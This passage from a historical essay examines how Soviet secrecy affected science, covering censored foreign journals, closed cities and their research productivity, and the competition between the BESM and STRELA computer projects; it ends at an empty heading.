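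Parrott used the references in Soviet articles to try to measure the overall delay in foreign work reaching Soviet scientists. If it arrived late, the foreign papers they cited should be older than the Soviet ones.

| Field | How much older the foreign sources were |
|---|---|
| Physical chemistry | about 4 months |
| Analytical chemistry | about 6 months |
| General metallurgy | nearly 2½ years |
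| Powder metallurgy | 3 years |
| Optics | 4½ years |
| Electrical engineering | 4.6 years |

Delay does not explain all of the larger gaps. An optics researcher might cite an old foreign classic because it was still the best source, and scientists in other countries may also cite older work from abroad than from home. Comparing the ages of foreign and domestic sources in, say, French journals would test this. The differences between fields are more informative. Chemistry and optics journals faced the same sorts of censors, so censorship alone is unlikely to explain why one gap was so much larger than the other.

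Soviet scientists complained about the censors. The biologist Zhores Medvedev described the postal controls in *The Medvedev Papers* (London, 1970), which Parrott cites on the subject. Under Gorbachev, the physical chemist Vitalii Goldanskii complained in *Ogonyok*, a popular Soviet magazine. The Scientist's *Soviet Scientist Raps Secrecy* quotes him on "a most powerful hunger for foreign science journals" in the technical colleges. Goldanskii said that copies of *Nature* and *Science* showed signs of censorship even at major institutes.

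Testimony like this is good evidence that the journals were censored, since researchers who used them could see that pages were missing. It is weak evidence of how much research suffered, because contented readers had no reason to write to *Ogonyok*. Goldanskii's examples of the missing articles also included "Nuclear Energy after Chernobyl" and "Glasnost in Soviet Physics", which sound like news and comment. Physicists who never saw them probably knew no less about physics as a result.

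### The closed shelves

Large Soviet libraries also had a restricted store, the *spetskhran*, for books and journals that the censors had taken off the open shelves. The public catalogue did not list them. According to Siddiqi, the store at the Lenin Library in Moscow, the country's largest library, grew from 36,500 to almost 130,000 books between 1948 and 1949, and held more than a million items by 1985. Most of the later additions were foreign. At Leningrad's largest library, foreign publications made up 97 to 99% of additions to the store from the 1950s on, but only 2% of additions to the open shelves.

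To use the Academy library's store, a researcher needed an application from their institute stating their post and exact topic. The institute's head had to sign it, and it had to bear a round seal. Postgraduates needed two signatures. Readers then promised in writing not to pass on what they learned. In the 1980s, about 1% of readers at the Academy's libraries had access.

This severely restricted historians and philosophers, but it is less clear how much it hurt scientists. A 1988 survey of the main kinds of literature in the Lenin Library's store listed banned Russian writing, foreign fiction, religion and philosophy, but no physics or engineering. However, Siddiqi says that ordinary readers also lost access to scientific works. For those who needed something from the store, the worst part of the procedure was probably having to state a topic in advance, because this prevented browsing.

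### Two registers of research

Much applied research never becomes an article and stays in a report at the institute that did the work. From 1967 the government tried to make such reports easier to find through a national centre called VNTITs, which registered unclassified projects and kept the final reports on microfilm. By 1975 it had 550,000 reports and dissertations and was sending out more than 13 million copied pages a year.

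A separate body, VIMI, handled classified reports. Soviet publications described it without mentioning classified work, so Parrott could see only part of what it did. VIMI seems to have looked for secret results that civilian industry could use. Institutes and factories sent it 13,000 sets of material between 1971 and 1975, and it advertised about two-thirds of them in bulletins. It kept no copies of the documents, so anyone who wanted one had to order it from the organisation that had done the work, which was supposed to reply within two months but often took much longer.

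Many reports never reached either register. A project needed a VNTITs number to get funding, but once researchers had spent the money, they had no reason to send in the results. Several specialists agreed that many projects also went unregistered. One Soviet writer claimed that institutes registered only 3% of their projects, but that can't be right if VNTITs had records of more than a million projects after eight years, as other Soviet sources report. At 3%, Soviet institutes would have been starting about four million projects a year, more than three for every researcher in the country.

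Parrott blames this mostly on ministries that did not care whether anyone else could use their results. Some organisations also kept quiet about their work because they had no copying machines and feared a flood of requests. Secrecy contributed more directly, because declassifying a report probably took extra time and researchers reportedly had to go to their first department to read the bulletin of current unclassified projects.

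### How much work did researchers repeat?

Parrott believed that slow publication often led Soviet scientists to repeat each other's work, but he wrote that the amount "cannot be calculated". The closest figure in his report is for patents. In 1966 the patent authorities accepted only 23% of applications from Soviet organisations and rejected the rest mainly because the applicants did not know about existing patents. If "mainly" means more than half, at least 38% of all applications were for something already patented.

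This is a lot of reinvention, but it's a poor measure of wasted research. A rejected application might represent an afternoon's idea or five years in a laboratory, and most research never leads to a patent. It is an even poorer measure of the effects of secrecy, since anyone with access to a patent library could have looked up the earlier inventions. The government opened more of these libraries, and by 1973–75 the acceptance rate had risen to about 37%. That was close to the rate in some Western industrial countries but still well below the American and French rates.

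Factory designers repeated a great deal of work for reasons unrelated to secrecy. They needed to know what machinery they could order, but in 1977 the official catalogues covered only 80% of the machines in regular production and came out 8 to 11 months late. Design institutes therefore compiled their own, in editions of 20 or 30 copies, and one institute corresponded regularly with about 1,200 factories to do so. The makers had no need to hide machines that were for sale. But each ministry was usually the only supplier of its products and could sell whatever it made, so it gained little by describing them properly.

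### A Soviet theory and American stealth aircraft

In 1962 a Moscow publisher released a book by the physicist Petr Ufimtsev on how radio waves scatter from objects with sharp edges. When a radar wave hits a metal surface, it creates electric currents that send out new waves, some of which return to the radar. The usual method of calculation, physical optics, treated each point on the surface as if it lay on an endless flat sheet. This works well in the middle of a panel but fails near its edges, where extra currents flow. Ufimtsev found a way to calculate the effect of those currents and add it to the physical optics result.

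The US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division translated Ufimtsev's book in 1971 as *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*. IEEE's *Physical theory of diffraction* credits the theory with a central role in the methods that Lockheed, an American aircraft maker, used to design stealth aircraft. Ben Rich, who led the Lockheed team, called it "the Rosetta Stone breakthrough for stealth technology". Engineers could use it to work out, before building anything, which shapes would reflect very little back to a radar. Lockheed engineer Denys Overholser reportedly turned the theory into a computer program within months of reading the book.

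In this case, the Soviet Union lost by publishing. Soviet engineers could have read Ufimtsev's book in their own language nine years before the translation, but *Pytor Ufimtsev*, a short online biography, reports that they all but ignored it. Keeping it secret would have done Soviet aviation little harm and might have slowed the Americans down. Nobody knows by how much, since Western researchers had their own theory of edges and might have managed without Ufimtsev's.

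However, to know to withhold the book, the reviewers who cleared it would have had to guess that a mathematical work on diffraction would help hide a bomber from radar. Soviet publishers issued about 34,000 titles in science and technology in 1965 alone. To be sure of keeping this one from Lockheed, the reviewers would have had to withhold a great many others that Soviet engineers used.

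## Did closed cities make their scientists less productive?

Some Soviet scientists lived in closed cities, guarded towns that the state built around weapons research or production and left off public maps. Residents faced the tightest restrictions in the country but also had some of its best supplies, so it isn't obvious whether living there helped or hurt their research. The one large statistical study of Soviet research towns found that these towns still do better than similar places, but it contains little about the closed ones.

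### Towns with a number for a name

The first closed cities came out of the atomic project. In October 1945 its managers wrote to Lavrentii Beria, Stalin's security chief, about where to put two secret plants, and labour-camp prisoners helped build what followed. Siddiqi (2021) argues in *Atomized urbanism* that the towns also adopted the camps' methods, chiefly physical isolation and deliberately misleading vocabulary. The two systems did change together. In April 1948 an order changed the postal addresses of the plutonium town now called Ozyorsk, for both private and official letters, and in May the Interior Ministry gave code names to a group of its camps. But Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, was another possible model. It had been a fenced town with a post-office box for an address since 1943.

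A closed city usually took the name of a large, distant town, plus a number. Sarov, the centre of nuclear weapons design, became Arzamas-16. Residents of Krasnoyarsk-26 were told to say they came from Krasnoyarsk, according to the photo essay *ZATO* (Novikov, 2016). Even after the Soviet Union's collapse, researchers still don't know exactly where to find Krasnodar-59, Novosibirsk-49, Omsk-5 and Perm-6, which appear on a list of Soviet research towns only under those names.

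*The long-run effects of R&D place-based policies* (Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia, 2020) describes the rules in closed cities. Visitors needed a permit and passed through checkpoints. Nobody could move in without KGB clearance, foreigners could not enter at all, and residents had to keep where they lived secret. In return, the state gave research towns, closed or not, better flats, fuller shops and more theatres and concerts than most Soviet citizens had.

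Russia officially identified its closed cities in 1992. Siddiqi puts their number at 45 in 2009 and 38 in 2019, and says it changed because the administrative definitions changed. The only population figure comes from a weak source, Boing Boing's *Russia has 44 secret cities with 1.5 million people*, which also reports that the defence ministry runs three-quarters of the cities and the state nuclear agency runs the rest. If that is roughly right, the average closed city has about 34,000 people, and most closed cities are not research centres.

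### Closed cities and science cities

A science city was a town, open or closed, that the Soviet government founded or developed around research. Schweiger and colleagues count 95 in Russia, while Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, counts 65, with three million people, so this category is also imprecise. The online appendix by Schweiger and colleagues lists 23 of the 95 as closed at some time. The others include Dubna and Obninsk, both centres of nuclear research, and Akademgorodok, the Academy of Sciences' town outside Novosibirsk. Schweitzer visited Akademgorodok in 1964 with several American colleagues and spent two evenings as a guest of its founder, the mathematician Mikhail Lavrentyev, which would have been unthinkable in a closed city such as Arzamas-16.

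However, an open town could have many secret laboratories. The list marks Korolyov, near Moscow, as never closed, yet it was the home of NII-88, the rocket institute that spent the autumn of 1954 searching for two lost reports. Most design bureaus for weapons, aircraft and military electronics were also guarded sites in ordinary towns, known only by a mailbox number. Their engineers could live next door to anyone. We can therefore learn about the effect of closing a town by comparing closed towns with open ones, but we learn much less about the effect of secrecy at work, which was common to both.

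### What the fence cost and what it bought

Closed cities made it harder for scientists to meet colleagues from outside. A specialist from another institute could not drop in on a seminar, and a foreign one could not come at all. A reader with questions about a resident's paper could not learn from it where the author really worked. Closed cities added less than one might expect to the limits on what scientists could read and print, because first departments and pre-publication review already restricted scientists everywhere. They mainly limited conversation, in which scientists often share things that never get into a paper, such as which methods failed.

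Changing jobs was also harder. Outsiders needed clearance to live in a closed city, which made it harder for institutes there to hire them. Leaving the city meant giving up a good flat, and there was often nowhere else in town to work. In their 2018 working paper, Schweiger and colleagues note that the research facilities were often the only significant economic activity in a science city. These obstacles kept scientists' skills in one town, when moving between laboratories would have spread them.

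However, the state gave the closed cities priority. It put laboratories, training institutes and pilot plants close together, and moved scientists there from all over the country. A physicist who needed an unusual part could have it made nearby instead of depending on a distant supplier. Good housing also helped recruit people who might otherwise have avoided secret work.

Closed cities also gave scientists skilled colleagues nearby. Schweiger and colleagues estimate that, in today's Russia, a town with 10% more highly skilled workers gets about 0.8 to 1.1% more out of each unit of labour and capital in its research and computing sectors, because people learn from one another. The Soviet benefit might have been smaller, since compartmentalization applied within cities as well as between them, and two engineers in the same building might have been unable to discuss their work. But everyone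 in a closed city had at least been cleared to enter it, and an approved colleague across the road was easier to consult than one in Leningrad.

Some of the duplicated work in closed cities was deliberate. The government built Snezhinsk, in the Urals, as a copy of Arzamas-16 so that weapons design would survive if an enemy destroyed one of the two, and so that the two would compete. After considering several regions, it chose a site near Ozyorsk, which could supply the new city. A count of repeated projects in the nuclear industry would have to leave out these planned ones, or at least not blame them on ignorance.

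### A physicist at Arzamas-16

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize as a dissident, worked at Arzamas-16 from 1950 to 1968. His career shows roughly what a scientist there could learn and tell others.

The closed town where Sakharov worked was not cut off from science, and he could follow foreign physics there. In 1964 an American experiment showed that certain particles break a symmetry between matter and antimatter. In 1967 Sakharov used that result to propose an explanation for why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter. A Soviet journal published the paper, which physicists still cite, while he was still employed in weapons work.

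Sakharov could not publish anything close to his official duties. In 1950 and 1951 he and his teacher Igor Tamm worked out how a magnetic field might hold a gas hot enough for nuclear fusion, the principle behind tokamak reactors. The purpose was to generate electricity, but their papers did not appear in the open literature until 1958. Until then, only Soviet physicists whom the state had brought into the programme could build on the idea. The seven-year delay cannot be blamed on the closed city, because the same rule covered fusion research in Moscow. The American and British governments also kept most of their fusion work secret until about 1958.

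Sakharov also had much better access to information than his neighbours. He joined the Academy in 1953, at 32, and could attend its meetings and talk to its members in Moscow. An ordinary engineer at Arzamas-16 could read the open journals that reached the town and the secret reports he needed for his own task, but he had no more right to know about the work at Snezhinsk than an engineer in Leningrad had. He might not even know the history of his own laboratory, since few people there had learned that the first Soviet bomb followed an American design that spies had obtained.

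So the restrictions most affected people whose names we don't know, which makes famous residents a poor sample. Sakharov's paper shows that good open science was possible in a closed city, but not how many papers other residents would have written elsewhere.

### How science cities fare today

The economists studied a larger sample. In the final version of their study, published in 2022, Schweiger and colleagues report that former science cities are more innovative and productive than similar towns, have more highly skilled workers, and pay them better. The 2020 draft gives the method and most of the numbers in detail.

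Comparing science cities with all other towns would be misleading, because the Soviet government did not choose their locations at random. About a third were near Moscow, and on average they had far more arms factories and people nearby than other places did. Schweiger and colleagues therefore paired each science city with an ordinary town that had been similar when the programme began. They compared towns on 18 characteristics, including location, climate, population at four censuses from 1897 to 1959, arms plants in 1947 and distance from a railway in 1943. They rescaled the differences so that characteristics with a wide range would not dominate, added them up, and chose the town with the smallest total. The two towns also had to match exactly on whether they were closed, were mountainous, had fresh water and already had a research institute in 1947.

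The method assumes that the choice between two similar towns did not depend on their economic prospects. This is plausible, because planners wanted forests that would keep spies away, or a site close to the Academy, and the few officials who knew about the project could not consult many experts. Harrison told the economists that he imagined the leaders choosing blindly.

Of the 84 municipalities with a science city, 79 had a match. The draft gave the following gaps, first for all these municipalities and then without the 14 towns that the Russian government has supported again since the early 2000s.

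| Science cities' advantage over matched towns | All | Without the 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of residents with a degree, 2010 | 4.6 points | 3.8 points |
| Share of jobs in research and computing | 2.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Monthly pay in those jobs | 5,117 rubles | 5,282 rubles |
| European patent applications, 2006–15 | 8.9 | 3.6 |

A patent with four inventors counts as a quarter of a patent for each inventor's town. Pay was about $170 a month, or roughly a quarter, higher than in the matched towns. In a later summary for CEPR, a network of economists, the same team put the gap at about $250 a month for highly skilled work and $100 to $120 for less skilled work.

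These effects are large and fairly robust. To explain away the patent result for all the cities, an unrecorded advantage would have to multiply a town's odds of becoming a science city almost fivefold. But most of the patent gap depends on the 14 supported towns. Either current government funding produces the patents, or the government chose to support the towns that were already the most inventive.

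### Why this doesn't answer the question

The comparison measures what a town gained from getting research institutes. For a closed town, the match on closed status makes the estimate

Y(research, closed) − Y(no research, closed)

where Y is whatever the economists are measuring, such as patents. The town without research is typically a military base behind a similar fence. To find out whether the fence held scientists back, we would need

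Y(research, closed) − Y(research, open)

for two towns with the same budget, in the same field. Matching on closed status was the right decision for a study of research spending, since it stops the effects of closure from contaminating the result. For the same reason, the result tells us nothing about closure.

The sample also included few closed towns. Seventeen of the 84 municipalities were closed, and five of those had no suitable match, so only 12 remained among the 79. The excluded towns included Seversk, Zheleznogorsk and Lesnoy, three of the five atomic towns that a 1954 decree made cities. Russia's statistical office does not release pay or employment figures for closed cities, so the pay gap in the table is based entirely on open ones.

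Schweiger and colleagues compared patents in two groups of towns, labelled "secrecy" and "usability", and found practically no difference (p = 0.962, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this big 96% of the time). But they grouped the towns by field, with aviation, rockets and nuclear science counted as secret, so the secrecy group includes the open towns of Dubna and Korolyov as well as the closed town of Sarov. The test suggests that towns with a military speciality have not done worse since the Soviet collapse, but it does not compare closed towns with open ones.

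Patents are an especially poor measure of secret research because a patent publishes the invention. A laboratory could make valuable discoveries about warheads and file no patents in Europe. Even if closed towns had fewer patents than open ones, we could not tell whether their scientists had invented less or kept more of their inventions secret.

The patents date from 2006 to 2015 and most of the other figures from about 2010, two decades after the Soviet Union ended. In between, Russian research spending fell from about 2% of national output in 1990 to 0.74% in 1992, while output itself was shrinking, and around half of the country's research jobs disappeared. The economists were therefore largely observing who had stayed. They estimated that skilled residents valued living in a science city at 46 to 63% of their pay, perhaps because moving was costly or because the city was home. The advantage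 in education was smaller but still present among people born after 1965 (3.4 points, compared with 5.5 for those born earlier). A town can keep its graduates for 20 years even if the laboratories that first attracted them were inefficient.

*The Fates of Soviet Secret Cities* (Chang and Becker, 2022) used the brightness of closed cities' lights at night to estimate their economic activity. Some of the cities that Russia kept closed have thrived, which Chang and Becker attribute mainly to skilled people and government support. Ukrainian ones, which lacked that support, were more likely to decline. This fits the idea that money mattered a great deal, but a town with a thriving economy may still have an unproductive laboratory.

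A better test would use towns whose status changed. Five of the 23 science cities that were once closed have since opened, including the shipbuilding centre of Severodvinsk and the physics town of Protvino. One could compare what their scientists published, with whom, and how often others cited them, before and after the towns opened. Funding collapsed in any town that opened in the 1990s, so the comparison would also need towns in the same fields that stayed closed and lost money at the same rate. Until somebody does this, it is a reasonable guess that closed cities made people like the ordinary engineer at Arzamas-16 less productive, but it is about as reasonable to guess that good equipment and good colleagues more than made up for the isolation.

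## Did secrecy delay the first Soviet computers?

The effect of secrecy is easier to judge in computing than in the closed cities, where nobody knows what the scientists would have done elsewhere. In the early 1950s, two Soviet teams were building large computers for the same government, each with little access to the other's work, and we know when their machines started running. Gerovitch (2001) reconstructed their history from Moscow archives in *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War*. The files show plenty of needless secrecy, but most of the delay that can be dated came from a late start and a shortage of parts.

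### Two small machines

Soviet mathematicians could read about electronic computers in their own language almost from the beginning. Their main journal, *Advances in Mathematical Sciences*, published an article on the American ENIAC in 1948. A year later it printed a full outline of the stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in the same memory as its numbers and so can work through a long calculation without anyone resetting it. The outline came from open Western publications. Soviet spies may have added to this. One intelligence officer in New York later wrote that he had obtained more than 20,000 pages of classified documents from seven agents in American companies between 1942 and 1946, some of them about computers. Bashir Rameev, who would help design one of the large Soviet machines, heard about ENIAC in 1947 from a BBC broadcast, which was illegal in the Soviet Union,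 according to Inventing Europe's *Computer secrets leaked via the... radio?*

Sergei Lebedev began work on the first Soviet stored-program computer in late 1948 at the electrical engineering institute he ran in Kiev, in a war-damaged former monastery building. *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (Malinovsky, 2010) reprints his log of the project. Malinovsky was an engineer who knew Lebedev and greatly admired him, so the documents he reprints are more reliable than his judgments. By April 1949 the team had circuits that could hold a single digit, and by September it had an arithmetic unit. The team first switched on a prototype on 6 November 1950, and the finished machine went into service on 25 December 1951.

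The MESM, whose name comes from the Russian for "small electronic calculating machine", had about 6,000 vacuum tubes, which heated the room so much that the staff had to remove part of the ceiling. The machine's first real job, a table for improving the accuracy of artillery, took nearly 250,000 operations and two and a half hours, or about 28 operations a second.

An even smaller group, nine designers and technicians under Isaak Bruk at the Energy Institute in Moscow, had the M-1 computer running by early 1952. One of them remembered the project as "semi-legal", almost Bruk's private hobby.

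EDSAC, a stored-program computer at Cambridge in England, ran its first program on 6 May 1949, exactly eighteen months before the Kiev prototype. The Kiev machine was late mainly because Lebedev began late, not because his team was slow. He told a closed meeting in January 1951 that his machine had taken a little over three years to design and build, whereas the foreign literature indicated five to ten years for such a machine. Soviet secrecy is unlikely to have held him back before 1948, because there was no Soviet computer to keep secret.

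Lack of interest explains the delay better than secrecy does. The president of the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences, a biologist, saw little use for computers and gave Lebedev little help. The armed forces relied on analogue devices, which represent numbers by physical quantities such as voltages. The government founded the Institute of Precise Mechanics and Computer Technology in Moscow in September 1948. The institute's first assignments were a control system for long-range missiles, an electrical simulator of a missile, and tables for anti-aircraft fire, none of which required a digital computer.

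### The Academy against the ministry

The leadership funded digital computers once it believed they would help with weapons. Mikhail Lavrentyev, the mathematician who later founded Akademgorodok, was an expert on explosions and reportedly wrote to Stalin about this. In January 1950 a secret decree launched work on two large machines. The Academy of Sciences would build the BESM at the Moscow institute, where Lavrentyev became director in March and put Lebedev in charge of the design. The Ministry of Machine-Building and Instrument Construction would build the STRELA ("Arrow") at its Special Design Bureau No. 245, under Yuri Bazilevsky and his deputy, Rameev. The team that finished first could expect its machine to go into serial production. Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* calls this a "capitalist-style competition".

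A state commission compared the two designs in April 1951. Lebedev promised 8,000 to 10,000 operations a second, and Bazilevsky promised 2,000. One member recalled Bazilevsky arguing that the STRELA could solve all the mathematical problems in the Soviet Union in four months, so nobody needed a faster machine. Lebedev replied that the STRELA was so slow that it would break down before it finished a problem. The commission let both teams go ahead.

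Paying for two machines was not obviously wasteful, because nobody in Moscow had built a large computer before, either design might have failed, and the Americans were building many at once. Any waste came from the two teams' failure to learn from each other.

### What the rivals knew

This was departmental secrecy of the usual kind. As late as 1955, when both machines had been running for two years, an engineer at the Academy's institute complained, referring to the ministry's work, that "We know more about foreign scientific research than about the domestic one". Gerovitch thinks it quite possible that ministry officials used classification as a pretext to hide technical details from a competitor. He has no document in which they admit this, but their later behaviour makes it easy to believe.

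The secrecy covered the projects' details more than their existence. At the closed meeting in January 1951, a colleague asked Lebedev what other computers the country was developing. Lebedev named Bruk's machine, the BESM and the ministry's project, and he knew that the ministry had switched from mechanical relays to electronics. According to Malinovsky, Lebedev explained the MESM at length to visitors from the ministry's bureau and helped them get a Kiev institute to develop magnetic tape storage. But when he went to see the STRELA, the staff showed him a machine packed in boxes, ready for shipping. That story comes from a former employee of the bureau, who had no reason to make it look petty.

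An earlier gap in knowledge lay between two branches of academic science. In September 1949 six people at the Moscow institute began developing the basic parts of a digital computer, including the circuits for storing and adding digits. Researchers in Kiev had already built such circuits. Petr Golovistikov, one of the six, knew about Bruk's project and the ministry's, but around January 1950, when he first met Lebedev, he was astonished to learn that a computer was well advanced in Kiev. Malinovsky adds that the Moscow institute's director did not know about the secret work in Kiev when he took up his post in July 1948, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, since Lebedev's log begins in October of that year.

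So a handful of engineers spent about half a year repeating work already done in Kiev. The repetition was still partly useful, because Golovistikov learned his trade in those months and went on to design the BESM's arithmetic unit.

Secrecy could also keep researchers in the same building apart. Lev Gutenmakher, who had a laboratory at the same institute, was developing a computer that used magnetic parts instead of vacuum tubes. He barred outsiders on grounds of secrecy, and few people ever learned much about the machine. Malinovsky saw it in about 1954 and found it slow and unreliable. If colleagues had been allowed in, they might have pointed out these problems earlier or helped Gutenmakher fix them.

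It is much harder to say what the BESM and STRELA teams lost by not talking. Gerovitch gives no example of one team having to solve a problem the other had already solved. There probably were some, because both teams planned to use the same unreliable kind of memory. The Academy's BESM was the faster design, so the ministry's team may have had more to learn.

### The missing tubes

The ministry withheld memory tubes, which were more useful than information. A fast computer needs a memory it can read without waiting, and in 1950 the best candidate was a special cathode-ray tube, similar to a television tube, that stored digits as spots of electric charge on its screen. According to Malinovsky, the ministry had a monopoly on these tubes and supplied them only to the STRELA.

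Lebedev had to use mercury memory instead. In this kind of memory, each digit is a pulse of sound travelling down a tube of mercury, and the computer has to wait for the right pulse to reach the end. The BESM had 64 such tubes for storage, each nearly a metre long, inside a giant temperature-controlled chamber in a room with its own exhaust hood. The tubes needed several hundred kilograms of mercury. Many failed within hours, and Lebedev practically lived in the room for two months while he adjusted them.

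The BESM passed its official trials in April 1953. Malinovsky says its mercury memory slowed it to the speed of the STRELA, about 2,000 operations a second, and other estimates are nearer 1,000. An Academy commission then compared the two machines and decided unanimously that the BESM had better prospects. The memory tubes arrived around the end of 1954, and with them the BESM averaged 8,000 operations a second. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *General Purpose Electronic Digital Computer BESM-1* confirms that the machine had both kinds of memory before it got a third, made of magnetic cores, but doesn't give the reasons for the changes.

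For about twenty months, the BESM, one of the country's two most important computers, ran at a quarter of its proper speed or less. At full speed, it could have done the same work in five months. This was a serious loss to a country with so few machines. Between November 1952 and July 1953, mathematicians from the institution that did the calculations for nuclear weapons and missiles used the MESM to carry out about 50 million operations. The BESM with its proper memory could have done those in under two hours.

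However, secrecy did not cause this delay. The 1951 commission had both teams' figures, so the government knew which machine would make better use of the tubes. A ministry that makes a scarce part and also competes with its customer has a reason to keep the part, even if everything about both machines is public. Even Malinovsky, who is angry about the episode, writes that the BESM was "not a secret project as much as it was a rival".

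The ministry may also have had too few tubes for two machines. Even ordinary vacuum tubes were so scarce that Bruk relied on Sergei Sobolev, the chief mathematician of the bomb programme, to get them for the small M-1. But if the two memories needed roughly similar numbers of tubes, the ministry should still have given them to the BESM, where they would have added about 6,000 operations a second, three times the STRELA's total speed.

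Karpova and Karpov (2011), in *History of the Creation of BESM*, transcribe a page from Lebedev's 1950 notebook that lists his difficulties. They think he wrote it to prepare for a meeting with government officials. He needed more offices and staff, and much more equipment. The supply of materials was "exceptionally poor", partly because he wanted small quantities and could not say in advance exactly what he would need. Engineers were hard to hire because the rival bureau paid better. He did not mention secrecy, but perhaps only because he knew better than to complain about it to officials. He also wrote that, with proper supplies, he could build the machine by the second half of 1952, and his team finished building it that summer. If secrecy slowed the construction of the BESM, Lebedev had already allowed for the delay in his estimate.

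### Keeping computers out of print

Secrecy more obviously harmed people who had no computer and wanted to learn about them. In 1949 Fedor Maiorov, who headed the department of computing machines at the Moscow Mechanical Institute, sent a publisher the first Soviet textbook on electronic computers. The proofs were ready, but Glavlit, the censorship agency, refused to allow publication, apparently because the confiscation of another book on a similar subject had frightened the censors. After two years Maiorov appealed to the Party's Central Committee, explaining that he had used only published Soviet and foreign sources and had not described any Soviet machines. The Central Committee's staff asked the ministry, which agreed to publication on the condition that the Military Publishing House print the book as a classified work.

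The decision hid nothing from foreigners, who could read Maiorov's sources themselves, but it kept the book from any Soviet student without a clearance. At the time, Lavrentyev and Lebedev were recruiting students from the colleges because there were hardly any specialists to hire. The decision is probably the clearest case of secrecy holding back Soviet computing, but it is impossible to estimate the delay in months. Some of those students would have learned faster with a textbook, but they were about to work beside the people who were inventing the subject.

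Translations of foreign books partly filled the gap. Most of the important Western works on computing appeared in Russian within two years of the original. The American handbook *High-Speed Computing Devices* came out in Russian in 1952. So did a long Swiss survey of electronic computers from 1951, which became the basic text for the first programming course at Moscow State University. A student in 1952 could read about foreign computers in these translations, but not in a Soviet book based on the same literature.

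The ministry also had some control over press coverage of computing. In August 1951 the government paper *Izvestiia* ran an article on Soviet computing. Lavrentyev complained to the Central Committee that a qualified foreign reader would conclude from it that the Soviet Union was ten years behind the United States. A year earlier he had told his own staff that they were ten to fifteen years behind. Petr Parshin, the minister, protested to Glavlit that the same article gave away too much. He asked that nothing about calculating machines appear in the press, on radio or television, or in cinemas without his ministry's knowledge, and the authorities agreed.

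After Stalin's death the Academy tried again. In July 1954 it declassified the BESM's existence and main specifications, showed the machine to a delegation from India, and asked the Central Committee for permission to announce it in the press. The ministry objected that only a special state commission could declassify a computer, and the Central Committee put off the announcement. The Academy hoped publicity would show that the BESM was better than the STRELA, and by now the ministry was clearly using the secrecy rules to prevent the comparison.

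That December Dmitrii Panov, the deputy director of the Academy's institute, sent the Central Committee a classified report arguing that the Soviet Union should admit to having computers. Panov wrote that denying it was like claiming that the country had no railways or electricity, and that nobody would believe it. He also argued that secrecy would make spying easier. If Moscow pretended to have no computers, its allies in Eastern Europe would ask the West for help building their own, and Western agents would get into their institutes.

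Panov was surely right that the secret was worth very little. Hiding which bomb or missile calculations the machines were doing could have protected the Soviet position, but he was not asking to reveal those. Keeping the BESM secret somewhat slowed Soviet computing and could do almost nothing to hold back the Americans, who had built far more computers.

His report had no effect for almost a year. In October 1955, Lebedev and other Soviet delegates described the BESM and a newer machine, the URAL, at a computing conference in Darmstadt, West Germany. This was the first official announcement that the Soviet Union had high-speed digital computers. Soviet readers heard about it afterwards, and Lebedev's own article on the machine appeared in *Pravda* on 4 December.

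### The campaign against cybernetics

Attacks on cybernetics also hindered Soviet computing in these years, and people often confuse this obstacle with secrecy. In 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, which compared brains with computers and argued that feedback governed animals and societies as well as machines. From about 1950 Soviet journalists, philosophers and psychologists attacked cybernetics as a reactionary pseudo-science intended to replace workers with obedient machines.

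The critics praised the computer as a real achievement and valuable to the economy, but objected to comparing it with a person. Designers therefore avoided such comparisons, writing "storage" instead of "memory" and "data" instead of "information". At the closed meeting in January 1951, one of Lebedev's colleagues objected to the term "logic operation", arguing that a machine could not perform one. Translators cut offending passages. When Claude Shannon's "A Mathematical Theory of Communication", the founding work of information theory, came out in Russian in 1953, the editor renamed it "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission" and added a preface denouncing Wiener.

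This was absurd, but the burden was fairly small. Gerovitch shows that a preface of this kind was usually enough to get a technical book past the censor. More philosophical books were held back, and Wiener's own did not appear in Russian until 1958.

The campaign did more harm to ideas about what computers were for. Engineers could safely present them as giant calculators for physics, but not as tools for biology or the study of society. Some knew this was too narrow. Several engineers in Bruk's laboratory read Wiener's book in English. At a discussion in 1954 Nikolai Matyukhin, who had led the construction of the M-1, pointed to American businesses and argued that a socialist country should use computers for economic planning. The first attempts came only in the late 1950s, by which time Matyukhin was designing computers for air defence.

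### How far behind?

Estimates of the Soviet lag depend heavily on what is being counted. In September 1950, Lavrentyev told his staff that the lag was ten to fifteen years. That can't be right if he meant working machines, because the world had known about ENIAC for less than five years. He was trying to get his institute to hurry, and he wanted it to catch up within five years.

The first working Soviet computer came more than two years after Britain's, a small experimental machine at Manchester nicknamed the Baby, which ran its first program on 21 June 1948. It came eighteen months after EDSAC, which Cambridge built for regular use. Lebedev's machine was still the first stored-program computer in continental Europe. Communications of the ACM, the magazine of an American computing society, lists Ukraine as the third country on the continent to develop its own computer, after Germany and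 Sweden, but describes the information on early Soviet machines as scanty and partly contradictory.

The number of machines was a much bigger problem. In a secret 1952 report, Lebedev and the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh counted eleven large digital computers working in the United States and ten more under construction. The Soviet Union had three under construction and none working. Lebedev and Keldysh wanted more money, so they had a reason to exaggerate the gap, but it is too large for a little exaggeration to matter.

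By 1955 the best Soviet computer, the BESM, was respectable. Karpova and Karpov, one of whom manages the museum of Lebedev's institute, write that it caused a sensation at Darmstadt as the fastest computer in Europe. Malinovsky ranks it with the best American machines, which is a bit generous, since the US Navy's NORC was roughly twice as fast. But there was still only one BESM. T-invariant traces the Soviet lag in information technology to the beginning of the industry in the 1950s, a claim that fits the number of Soviet machines much better than their design.

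The rivalry made the shortage worse. The ministry won the contest for serial production, and its factory made seven STRELAs, each of which had 6,200 tubes and took up 300 square metres, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. *Strela-1, the First Soviet computer* (2006) calls the machine "a political success but a technological failure". Factories did not start making a version of the BESM until about 1958. If the government had chosen the BESM in 1953, it could have had several times as much computing power from the same number of computers.

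Secrecy may have contributed to that choice. Scientists outside the two teams could not compare the machines and say publicly that the ministry's was worse. But the officials who chose had enough expert advice, and in 1953 the BESM looked no faster than its rival. It was using mercury memory then, partly because the ministry had kept the tubes.

### Who got the machines

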